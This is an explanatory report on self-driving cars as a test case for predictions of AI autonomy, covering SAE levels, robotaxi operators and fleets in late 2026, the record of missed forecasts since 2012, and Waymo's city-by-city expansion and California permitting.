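# Self-driving cars as a test case for predictions of rapid AI autonomy

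## What full driving autonomy means and where it stands in late 2026

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that computers steer, accelerate and brake, using cameras and, in most designs, radar and laser sensors. In a 1995 demonstration, Navlab 5, a minivan that Carnegie Mellon University researchers had fitted with a camera and a computer, steered itself for about 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while two of the researchers worked the pedals. Twenty-five years later, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began letting the general public ride around the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. For much of the time in between, and especially after 2012, executives and officials predicted that driverless cars were a few years off. By the end of 2026, people in the United States, China and the Gulf ride in them, but only in areas and conditions that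 the operator has chosen. Because the wait was so long, people who doubt that AI systems in general will soon work unattended often cite self-driving cars as evidence.

### The SAE levels

Carmakers have used the phrase "full autonomy" loosely. Engineers and regulators mostly rely on a scale from 0 to 5 that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 2014. The levels depend on whether the person or the system steers and sets the speed, watches the road, and steps in when something goes wrong, and on whether the system works everywhere or only in some conditions. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, though the car may have a warning chime or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, handles speed.

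A Level 2 system is driver assistance. It controls steering and speed together, but a person must watch the road the whole time and be ready to correct it at any moment, even without a warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the best-known example. It can drive from one address to another through city traffic, but the person at the wheel remains responsible.

At Level 3, the system also monitors the road. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021 for slow motorway traffic, let the driver look away and read. When it reached its limits, it sounded an alert and gave the driver about ten seconds to take over.

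At Level 4, nobody has to take over the driving. If a sensor fails or the street ahead floods, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo's taxis work this way inside the areas where the company operates them. In this report, a robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries passengers for hire with nobody driving. Level 5, which no car has reached, removes the limits on where and when the car can drive itself. A Level 5 car could, for example, take a passenger over a mountain road in heavy rain, in a country where its makers had never tested it, as well as a competent human driver could.

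A system can be a very good Level 2 product and still be nowhere near Level 4, because Level 4 removes the person who catches its mistakes. Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 kilometres. A typical American motorist supervising it would have to step in about twice a year, and might think it excellent. Baidu (2026), the Chinese search and AI company, reported in its third-quarter results that its ride service, Apollo Go, drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously that quarter. Over that distance, the same error would occur some 3,400 times, with no driver to step in.

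The level also depends on what the maker requires of the person, even if the car completes a trip without error. Tesla offers rides under the name Robotaxi in eight cities in Texas and Florida and in the San Francisco Bay Area, but a person still supervises the Bay Area rides (Amar Ujala, 2026). On SAE's scale, those rides are driver assistance with a hired driver. The scale is an engineering classification, and courts and legislatures decide who pays after a crash.

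### Operating areas, safety drivers and remote staff

Every Level 4 car has an operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which its makers designed it to work. Operators limit the domain largely because of the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to decide whether a system is safe. A car that stays on familiar city streets in mild weather meets fewer of them. A domain can also shrink. On 11 November 2026 California's motor-vehicle regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after incidents that included driving into a construction zone, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, as Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

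The part of the domain that riders notice is the geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the robotaxi will not drive. Some geofences cover only a few neighbourhoods. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began in Atlanta around Atlantic Station, Woodward and Home Park, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come* (2026). Others are very large. The Chinese operator Pony.ai used to run separate zones in central Guangzhou and the outlying district of Nansha. It has since joined them into a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and riders can now book trips between the two.

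A safety driver sits in a test car, watches the system and must take over when it fails. Companies use safety drivers on the way to Level 4 and return to them when they lose confidence in part of the domain. Waymo did this in November, when it continued testing on freeways with what it calls "trained autonomous specialists" behind the wheel. Distances that companies describe as autonomous often include this kind of driving. Singh noted in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that a little over 190 million of the 300 million kilometres Baidu claimed for Apollo Go by the spring of 2026 were driven without a safety driver in the car.

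Remote assistance means that staff elsewhere help a driverless car when its software cannot work out what to do, such as when a fallen branch half blocks a street. The car sends them images and a question. They answer it, perhaps by confirming that there is room to pass, and the car does the driving. In remote control, by contrast, a person in an office steers the car over a video link. One helper can serve several cars, which accounts for much of the hoped-for saving over an ordinary taxi. WeRide, another Chinese operator, has built a business abroad in which local partners pay for and run the cars while it provides the driving technology and remote support, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

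A car with an empty driver's seat can still depend on people and outside equipment. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. Police blamed a "system failure", and 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, traced it to Baidu's cloud systems. One stranded passenger said the car's emergency button cut him off each time he pressed it, and he reached the helpline only after more than 20 calls.

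### Who carries passengers, and how many

Waymo is the largest American operator. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed, and on 2 December *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News), citing TechCrunch, put the total at 15 markets. The familiar figure of more than 500,000 paid rides a week dates from earlier in the year, up from about 50,000 in May 2024. The best recent figure is for California alone, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). With a dozen markets outside California, the national total may well have passed half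 a million by a wide margin, but the September data predate the freeway ban. Waymo doesn't disclose exact fleet sizes, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

Tesla's position is less clear. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, took its first public riders in Austin in September, and the federal road-safety regulator then opened an investigation. Public rides expanded to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). A Texas state register listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), but registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. By the end of the month the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, and riders had logged sightings of 518 of them, Hale wrote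 in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Hale's article ran on a little-known news site, and riders will miss some cars, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many Cybercabs are in service.

Mileage doesn't settle whether cars have reached full autonomy. Tesla announced on 3 September that its fleet had passed one million miles without supervision, as James reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). Three months later it claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles. Tesla has invited some customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, with deliveries planned for December. Tesla has missed many such dates, but if it meets this one, private customers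 would own a Level 4 car.

Zoox builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel and has seats that face each other. It serves the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders, according to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026); in Santa Monica it carries only employees and their friends and families so far. For most of the time it has served the public, Zoox could not charge a fare. American regulators gave permission at the end of July, the first for a vehicle without manual controls, as Moon reported in *Amazon's Zoox is the first steering wheel-free robotaxi to get regulatory approval* (2026). Since 16 November, Uber has also sent Zoox cars to some customers in Las Vegas who order an ordinary ride, according to RTTNews' *Zoox Robotaxis Now Available On Uber Platform In Las Vegas* (2026).

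After the Wuhan failure, Baidu stopped service in the city on 1 April. By the end of that month the government had stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding cars or entering new cities, according to a Bloomberg story. Reuters relayed the story in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* but could not verify it. Permits resumed in July, San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), and by 3 August Apollo Go was taking bookings again in parts of Wuhan.

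Baidu's most impressive ridership figures predate that interruption. In a filing on the last quarter of 2025, Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides, with a peak of more than 300,000 in a week, and more than 20 million rides in all by February. By August the total was just over 23 million, according to Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), so Apollo Go seems to have added about as many rides in roughly half a year as it had in that one quarter. Baidu gave no ride total in its third-quarter results but reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. Pony.ai and WeRide kept running through the spring and have grown since. Pony.ai aims for 3,500 robotaxis in 20 cities by the end of the year, and WeRide now earns more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China.

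| Operator | Where it runs | Fleet | Weekly rides | Anyone in the car besides passengers? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US markets (2 Dec 2026) | 1,321 registered in Texas (17 Nov 2026); national total not disclosed | Over 500,000 paid (earlier in 2026); about 357,000 in California alone (Sep 2026) | No (Nov 2026) | UA.News, Teslarati, Hubbard, Kelety |
| Tesla | Eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area (12 Nov 2026) | 1,507 registered in Texas (17 Nov 2026) | Not stated | A supervisor in the Bay Area; none reported elsewhere (12 Nov 2026) | Amar Ujala, Teslarati |
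| Zoox | Parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas (21 Nov 2026) | Not stated | Not stated; over 1 million riders in all (21 Nov 2026) | No (21 Nov 2026) | L.A. Times |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | "Footprint" of 30 cities, tests included (Oct 2026) | Over 1,000 in Wuhan, before the outage (Mar 2026) | Peak above 300,000 (last quarter of 2025) | No, on the rides counted (last quarter of 2025) | Baidu, Singh, Baidu |
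| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen (Apr 2026); starting in three more Chinese cities (Nov 2026) | 2,768 (30 Sep 2026) | Not stated | No, in commercial service with its newest models (Nov 2026) | Reuters, Pony AI |
| WeRide | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi and Dubai, among others (Nov 2026) | Over 2,300 (31 Oct 2026), about 600 of them in the Middle East | Not stated; 21 rides per car per day in China (third quarter of 2026) | No, on driverless cars booked through Uber abroad; otherwise not stated (Nov 2026) | WeRide |

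City counts are the least comparable of these figures. Baidu's 30 include London and Hong Kong, where Apollo Go is still testing, and Tesla's list includes a place where a person supervises every ride. Even for Waymo, counts differed on the day of the September launches, when Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas and Compton counted 14 cities. The number of rides with nobody at the wheel would be the fairest measure, but only Waymo and Baidu have a weekly figure. Miles are a poor substitute because Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger.

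### Software agents

A software agent is an AI system that uses computer tools to carry out tasks with many steps. To fix a bug, for example, a coding agent searches the files, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. Some companies now sell both driving autonomy and software agents. Baidu's results cover both Apollo Go and DuMate, its "general work agent", which combines office tasks with writing code. People compare the two kinds of autonomy because developers demonstrated both long before either could work unsupervised. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition published videos of its agent Devin finishing programming jobs, but developers who used such tools still had to check the output, much as a driver must watch a Level 2 car. The comparison is weakest for reversible errors, which people can find and undo with little effort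 before they do lasting harm. A bad edit that a developer spots before release is reversible, but hitting a pedestrian is not.

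## Forecasts of driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

People who predicted driverless cars rarely said exactly what they meant. It might have been a taxi service open to the public, robotaxis in most cities, or a car that buyers could leave to drive itself. Waymo has offered public rides since October 2020. No country has robotaxis in most of its cities, and as of early December 2026 no carmaker is known to have delivered a private buyer a car that needs no driver. So the same forecast could be off by a few years if it referred to public rides and by a decade or more if it referred to either of the others.

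### Companies and officials, 2012 to 2018

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, signed a law at Google's headquarters that let companies test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the audience that a broad group of employees would try the cars within a year and that the public would get them "several years after that", according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012). He added that people could count on one hand the years before they would "be able to experience this". Five years later Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, was giving selected Phoenix households rides with safety drivers, which arguably met that last forecast.

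Chris Urmson, who then ran the Google project, gave the best-remembered forecast of the period. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, a TED talk of March 2015, he said that his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". He was describing an aim, and half joking, but MyJoyOnline reported it in *Google wants self drive cars by 2020* as a plan to make the technology standard on the roads within five years. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the most persistent sceptic in this history. In May 2019, a few months before Urmson's son could get his licence, Brooks pointed out in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that Waymo's Phoenix trial was open to only 400 approved people.

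Outside Tesla, the boldest forecasts came in 2015 and 2016. Wang Jin of Baidu said in 2015 that Chinese consumers would be able to buy its driverless cars by 2020, according to a 2021 Gizmodo article on failed predictions. Anthony Foxx, the US transportation secretary, told The Verge in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would be operating across the country by 2021 and that families would call one from home to get to work or school. John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder, wrote on Medium that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years. Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car without pedals or a steering wheel by 2021, for use in a "predefined area". A 2019 Quartz timeline dates that remark to 2015, but Ford announced the plan in August 2016.

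In 2021 Phoenix was the only American metropolitan area where anyone could hail a car with no one in the driver's seat. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, had admitted in 2019 that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", and in 2022 Ford closed Argo AI, the start-up that was building its driving system. In 2016 Lyft had set 2021 as the date for a mostly autonomous service, but in its 2019 stock-market filing it moved the date to 2029.

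Waymo also overestimated how fast it would grow, although its cars worked. In March 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, which it estimated could provide about a million trips a day, and in May it added an option to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Seven years later it had 1,500 cars, according to a company press release cited in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The 500,000 paid rides a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026 are about a fourteenth of the rate it had expected from the Jaguars alone.

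### Tesla's dates and its service in Texas and Florida

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has given more dates for driverless cars than anyone else. In December 2015 he told Fortune that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2017 he said owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years.

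The cross-country drive did not take place on time. According to Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*, Musk conceded in autumn 2018 that it was "extremely difficult to achieve a general solution for self-driving that works well everywhere". He made his largest promise at an investor event in April 2019, saying that a million Teslas would be on the road the next year with hardware reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention", and that owners who lent their cars to a Tesla taxi network could earn as much as $30,000 a year. Brooks tweeted that no Tesla taxis would be carrying paying members of the public without a safety driver at the end of 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies and usually an enthusiast, offered to eat the million cars if Musk was right. Musk's prediction did not come true.

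Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. The next month Musk told analysts that Tesla's autonomous rides would probably be available to half the US population by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (September 2026). In October 2025 he said there would be 500 cars in Austin by December. In November he said only that the fleet would double, which Brooks took to mean about 60 cars. Employees continued to ride along on paid trips until the new year.

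The service has since grown. Tesla's first safety report counts miles driven without a monitor from 22 January 2026. According to Teslarati, the Dallas cars, which began driving without monitors in April, had covered 608,130 such miles by 18 October, more than in any other city except Austin. Riders can now also use the service in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to those states' light regulation. Even if the service covered the entire metropolitan areas of all eight cities, it would reach only about a tenth of the US population.

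The service is also limited within the cities it covers. In October Tesla still planned to extend its hours to 24 a day, use faster roads and operate in more kinds of weather, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Its Dallas cars began running around the clock only on 11 November.

Mileage gives a rough check on the pace. James noted that Tesla's unsupervised total was 380,000 miles in late July, and MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) put it at nearly two million by the October results. If the ten million miles that Tesla claimed in December were all unsupervised, the cars would have had to add about eight million in at most nine weeks, several times the earlier rate. The Texas fleet grew over the autumn, but probably not enough to account for that, so the ten million most likely includes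 supervised miles.

Tesla's statements in October 2026 mixed caution with its earlier confidence. Musk said that robotaxis would not affect Tesla's results that quarter, would start to be noticeable in the second quarter of 2027 and would probably be a big business by the second half of that year. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, saw a clear path to millions of vehicles in the coming months but did not name markets or dates. Although Tesla often blames regulators for delays, he said that the main obstacles were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

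Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Elluswamy expects owners of ordinary Teslas to get unsupervised driving "somewhere around Q2 next year". Many of the owners who have waited longest will not benefit, because their cars have Hardware 3, a computer that Tesla introduced at the 2019 event and described as sufficient for full self-driving. Tesla has since acknowledged that cars with that computer can't drive unsupervised. A question about free upgrades ranked fifth in the shareholder vote before the October call, but Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it and read out nine others, including some that ranked lower.

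Privately owned Cybercabs will arrive sooner if Tesla keeps to its December date. Early buyers may be able to use them only in certain areas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026), so a car bought in Austin might not work in Colorado. Musk said that Tesla itself would own the vast majority of Cybercabs.

| Who, when and where | Claim | Deadline | Position at the deadline | How late, and on what | Reported by |
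|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google; bill signing, Sep 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" | 2017 | Selected Phoenix households, with safety drivers | Public rides: 3 years | Mountain View Voice |
| Chris Urmson, Google; TED talk, Mar 2015 | His son's driving test: "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Late 2019 | 400 approved riders in Phoenix (May 2019) | Public rides: 1 year. Most cities: still unmet | MyJoyOnline, Brooks |
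| Wang Jin, Baidu; 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale | Private cars: unmet 6 years on | Gizmodo |
| Elon Musk, Tesla; Fortune interview, Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 2017 | Driver assistance only | Private cars: unmet 9 years on | Brooks |
| Anthony Foxx, US transportation secretary; 2016 | Autonomous vehicles across the country | 2021 | Public rides in the Phoenix area | Most cities: unmet 5 years on | The Verge |
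| Mark Fields, Ford; CNBC interview, Aug 2016 | "No gas pedal, no steering wheel" | 2021 | No such Ford in service | Public rides: never by Ford; Zoox got permission to charge for such rides in 2026 | Quartz |
| John Zimmer, Lyft; Medium post, Sep 2016 | "The majority" of Lyft rides "within five years" | 2021 | Human drivers on nearly all rides | Most cities: unmet 5 years on | Gizmodo |
| Elon Musk; call with reporters, Oct 2016 | A cross-country drive, "hands-free" | End of 2017 | Not done | Private cars: unmet 9 years on | Quartz |
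| Waymo; announcements, Mar and May 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chryslers | Early 2020s | 1,500 cars as late as May 2025 | Most cities: still unmet | Waymo, Brooks |
| Elon Musk; investor event, Apr 2019 | A million cars in which "no one needs to pay attention" | 2020 | None | Private cars: unmet 6 years on | Brooks |
| Elon Musk; earnings call, Jul 2025 | Rides for half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin, with monitors; the Bay Area, with drivers | Most cities: unmet a year on | Los Angeles Times, Brooks |
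| Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla; earnings call, Oct 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "somewhere around Q2 next year" | Mid-2027 | Not yet due | Private cars: open | Lambert |

### How the sceptics did

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he made them because he saw "an immense amount of hype" and people were drawing conclusions from it, such as that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

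Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not serve a major American city, even from fixed pick-up points, before 2021, or ten major cities before 2025. Both forecasts were correct, the first narrowly. Waymo's public service of October 2020 met the three tests he had set in 2019, because it had no safety driver, carried paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and ran on ordinary streets. It did not contradict his first forecast, mainly because it operated in suburbs rather than a major city. Brooks also predicted that no city would have driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In his scorecard of January 2025, he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early.

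Brooks has hedged that concession. Waymo's cars depend on remote staff, and on gig workers who will, for instance, shut a door that a passenger left open, so in his view the company hasn't delivered what people promised in 2018. He has a point, since remote staff cost money and Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help. But a car that gets remote assistance can still be Level 4, and a rider who gets home in a car with no driver in it has what most of the forecasters were describing. Brooks has since relented a little. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from the middle of 2026, he lets services like Waymo's count when judging his forecast that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028.

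In the same post, Brooks declared that forecast correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. Waymo has since reached 15 markets, up from five a year earlier. Tripling again would bring it to 45, still short of fifty, so the forecast will probably prove correct, but by a smaller margin than Brooks expected.

His scoring also favours him. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens early, and it counts as right even if the event never happens. He has done worse when he committed to a latest date. He expected some major city to bar human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says that this is in "grave danger". Of twenty predictions by executives that he collected in 2017, eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, and he counts none of them as met. His definitions are strict, but looser ones would not add many successes.

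He was wrong about Tesla's recent progress. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". The Cybercab took its first public riders eight months later and now carries the public in two cities, though whether this counts as realistic deployment may depend on the federal investigation into how Tesla certified the car.

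Urmson's forecast had changed a lot by 2019, when he ran Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Brooks quoted him as saying that driverless cars would spread over "the next 30 to 50 years", and took this as an estimate for cars that could go anywhere. A reader replied with longer quotations, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the decades after that. This is close to what has happened so far, but he also expected tens of thousands of cars within those five years, which was still far too optimistic.

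Others came closer to predicting "never", and their forecasts have been less accurate. One commenter on Brooks's 2019 essay called a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel "sci-fi and fantasy". Brooks replied "I largely agree" but added that capable self-driving cars would come eventually. In January 2024, after California ordered the robotaxi company Cruise off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said that the sceptics had been "ultimately validated". The order didn't cover Waymo, which still carries passengers there with nobody at the wheel.

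### How expert estimates moved

The consultancy McKinsey is one of the few organisations to have asked the same kind of expert the same question twice. It surveyed industry executives in 2021 and 2023, and reported that the dates they expected for driverless cars had slipped by two to three years. In 2023, therefore, the executives thought driverless cars were at least as far away as they had in 2021.

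Individual forecasts from the 2010s vary too much to have all rested on the same evidence. Morgan Stanley predicted cars capable of complete autonomy as early as 2018 and full market penetration by 2026. IHS Markit, a research firm, forecast that 21 million cars capable of full autonomy would be sold in 2035. The engineering society IEEE predicted that three in four vehicles would be fully autonomous by 2040. The last two forecasts can hardly both be right, because people buy roughly 90 million vehicles a year and keep them for more than a decade.

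As the industry learned how hard the problem was, Urmson's and Lyft's forecast horizons grew longer, and Quartz noted that by 2019 few companies would give a specific date. Musk's horizon instead shrank from about two years in 2015 and 2017 to about a year in 2019 and six to nine months in 2026. His latest forecast may prove more accurate than the earlier ones, since Tesla now has cars on the road with nobody in them, but his past forecasts are no reason to expect that.

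### Why so many dates were wrong

Many forecasters had seen demonstrations of driverless cars and assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert. None of the 15 teams finished, and the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles. Five finished the following year, and in 2007 six completed a course with traffic and street signs. Anyone who had watched that progress, as Google's founders had, could reasonably expect the remaining problems to be solved within a few years.

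A good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, however. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 3,000 miles on average has a better than one-in-three chance of crossing the United States without making any, and a company that films several attempts can show the best one. Human drivers in the United States go about half a million miles between police-recorded crashes. Brooks made the same point to a Tesla enthusiast in 2019, writing that average performance is no guide to the unusual cases that were delaying deployment. He had been in the room in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his van had driven itself on a motorway at 90 kilometres an hour.

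Vague targets were also part of the problem. Brin never said who would "experience" the cars, or where. Musk's 2019 promise could mean a million cars with the right computer installed or a million working taxis, and listeners took it both ways. Narrow forecasts held up best. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it was about three months late. McKinsey wrote the same year that Level 4 cars would probably appear within five years, in specific places and for specific uses, and that proving them safe could take years because they would have to handle so many uncommon situations. But a precise forecast could still be wrong, as when Ford described its car, service area and date quite exactly and then never built the car.

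Companies also had a financial reason to be optimistic in public. Musk told buyers in 2019 that it would be "financially insane" to choose anything but a Tesla, because the car would earn money as a taxi. Brooks thinks this prospect persuaded many people to pay in advance for software that did not yet exist. Tesla now has 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system. At the American price of $99 a month, they would bring in about $500 million a quarter, which is under 2% of its revenue, so investors are mostly paying for what they expect the system to become. Tesla's shares rose 26% between the end of July and the Cybercab launch in September, and fell nearly 6% the day after an event that offered little detail.

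The need for money doesn't explain every forecast. Foxx was a public official with no cars to sell. Travis Kalanick had a strong interest in cheap driverless taxis when he ran Uber, but in 2014 he called the change a "multi-decade transition" and suggested looking again in 2035. The need for money seems to better explain why Musk kept giving short dates after 2018, when he had already said how hard the problem was. He had promised one million robotaxis for 2020. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of the same number in operation, according to Kothari.

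## Waymo's expansion city by city and the freeway ban

Waymo fell far short of its 2018 fleet plans, but it has given the public driverless rides for six years. It did this by adding places and road types one at a time and postponing the car most forecasters had in mind, one that can drive anywhere.

### How a limited domain makes driverless cars possible

A limited domain spares the car many rare situations and makes testing more informative. If a company tests on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather as its paid service, the results are direct evidence about that service. A company that wants its car to work everywhere has to guess how far results from one place apply to another.

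Detailed maps are another benefit. Before a service opens, Waymo's staff drive the streets in cars with laser scanners and record the kerbs, lane lines, crossings, signs and traffic lights. The software compares its sensor data with this map, so it can locate the car to within centimetres and focus on whatever is moving or has changed. But the map goes out of date when a road crew shifts a lane, and the software must then use the sensor data where the two conflict.

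On paper, Waymo's domain is already very wide. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a document for California's regulators, includes freeways, rural roads and car parks, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. It always excludes places outside the mapped area and roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can restrict its cars further whenever it likes, for instance at certain hours or near certain road features. It did so after some cars drove into floodwater. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo's first remedy was to tighten the weather limits and update the maps.

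The declared domain is therefore a poor guide to where the cars drive well, because it lists kinds of road and doesn't account for temporary changes such as a freeway lane closed for repairs.

When conditions fall outside the domain, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. If a specialist is at the wheel, the system also alerts that person, who may take over. When Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in 2018, it said that a car in a situation it is not prepared for "comes to a safe stop until it does understand how to proceed", Smart Cities Dive reported. This rule works only if the software detects the problem. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the rule does not trigger a stop.

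The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enforces the boundary as well. Its draft rules required manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the declared domain (California DMV, 2025). Since the DMV revised its rules in April 2026, local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-entry zone, such as around a fire. Driverless cars already inside the zone must leave, according to Sierra Daily News.

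### From mapping to public rides

Waymo follows roughly the same steps in each new city. It first maps the area. Specialists then sit behind the wheel while the software drives, and engineers look for local features it handles badly. Next the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, at first empty or with employees as passengers. Waymo then opens rides to invited members of the public, then to anyone with the app, and later enlarges the service area.

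California's permits follow a similar sequence: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California DMV has adopted rules that require a company to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles across the intended domain before applying to deploy. American drivers average about ten times that distance between police-recorded crashes, so the testing can show that a company knows its streets but is too short to show much about whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

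Few companies get through all the permit stages. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that had received permits to test without one. Three had received permits to deploy with no human driver, and the committee described only Waymo as still operating under such a permit.

Waymo took longest to launch in Phoenix. It began testing in the city's suburbs in 2016, when it was still a Google project, and removed the person from the driver's seat of some test cars in October 2017. It opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, about four and a half years after the first tests.

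Waymo's starting point in San Francisco is harder to date, because Google had driven around the Bay Area for years. The California DMV dates Waymo's permission to test with safety drivers to 2014 and its driverless testing permit to October 2018. Employees began riding in the city without a driver in March 2022, and Waymo opened the service to everyone two years and three months later, in June 2024.

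San Diego is the clearest example from 2026. Waymo sent cars there with specialists early in 2025, won the DMV's approval that November and began public rides in September 2026. The process took about 20 months, less than the driverless stages alone had taken in San Francisco. Denver opened on the same day, about a year after the first cars arrived there.

So the interval has shortened, though by less than these dates imply. Compton reported that Waymo opened San Diego, Denver and Tampa gradually, to people from a waiting list of tens of thousands, whereas the earlier end dates are for services open to everyone. Waymo also now has to check only whether a system that works in several cities works in the next, not whether its cars can work without a driver at all. It told the regulators that the technology had proved "highly transferable".

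The time regulators take has been less predictable. In California, the DMV decides whether the cars may drive themselves, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan, which covers topics including how riders find the right car, how they reach staff, and what the company does if someone outside the car threatens them. The dates below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

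| Area | DMV approval | Waymo's request to the commission | Commission's approval | Time with the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | By December 2022 | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 8 months |
| Los Angeles | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 6 weeks |
| San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | Under 8 weeks |
| San Diego and other areas | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 6½ months |

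The full commission had to vote on San Francisco because it was Waymo's first request. Staff could approve later requests, and did so quickly until San Diego. In May 2026, staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it stops children from riding alone and protects passengers when many cars fail at once. San Diego's transit agency had also objected, citing the lack of any local say among other issues, but staff ruled its objections outside the scope of the review. Waymo added to the delay by waiting more than two months after the DMV's approval to apply.

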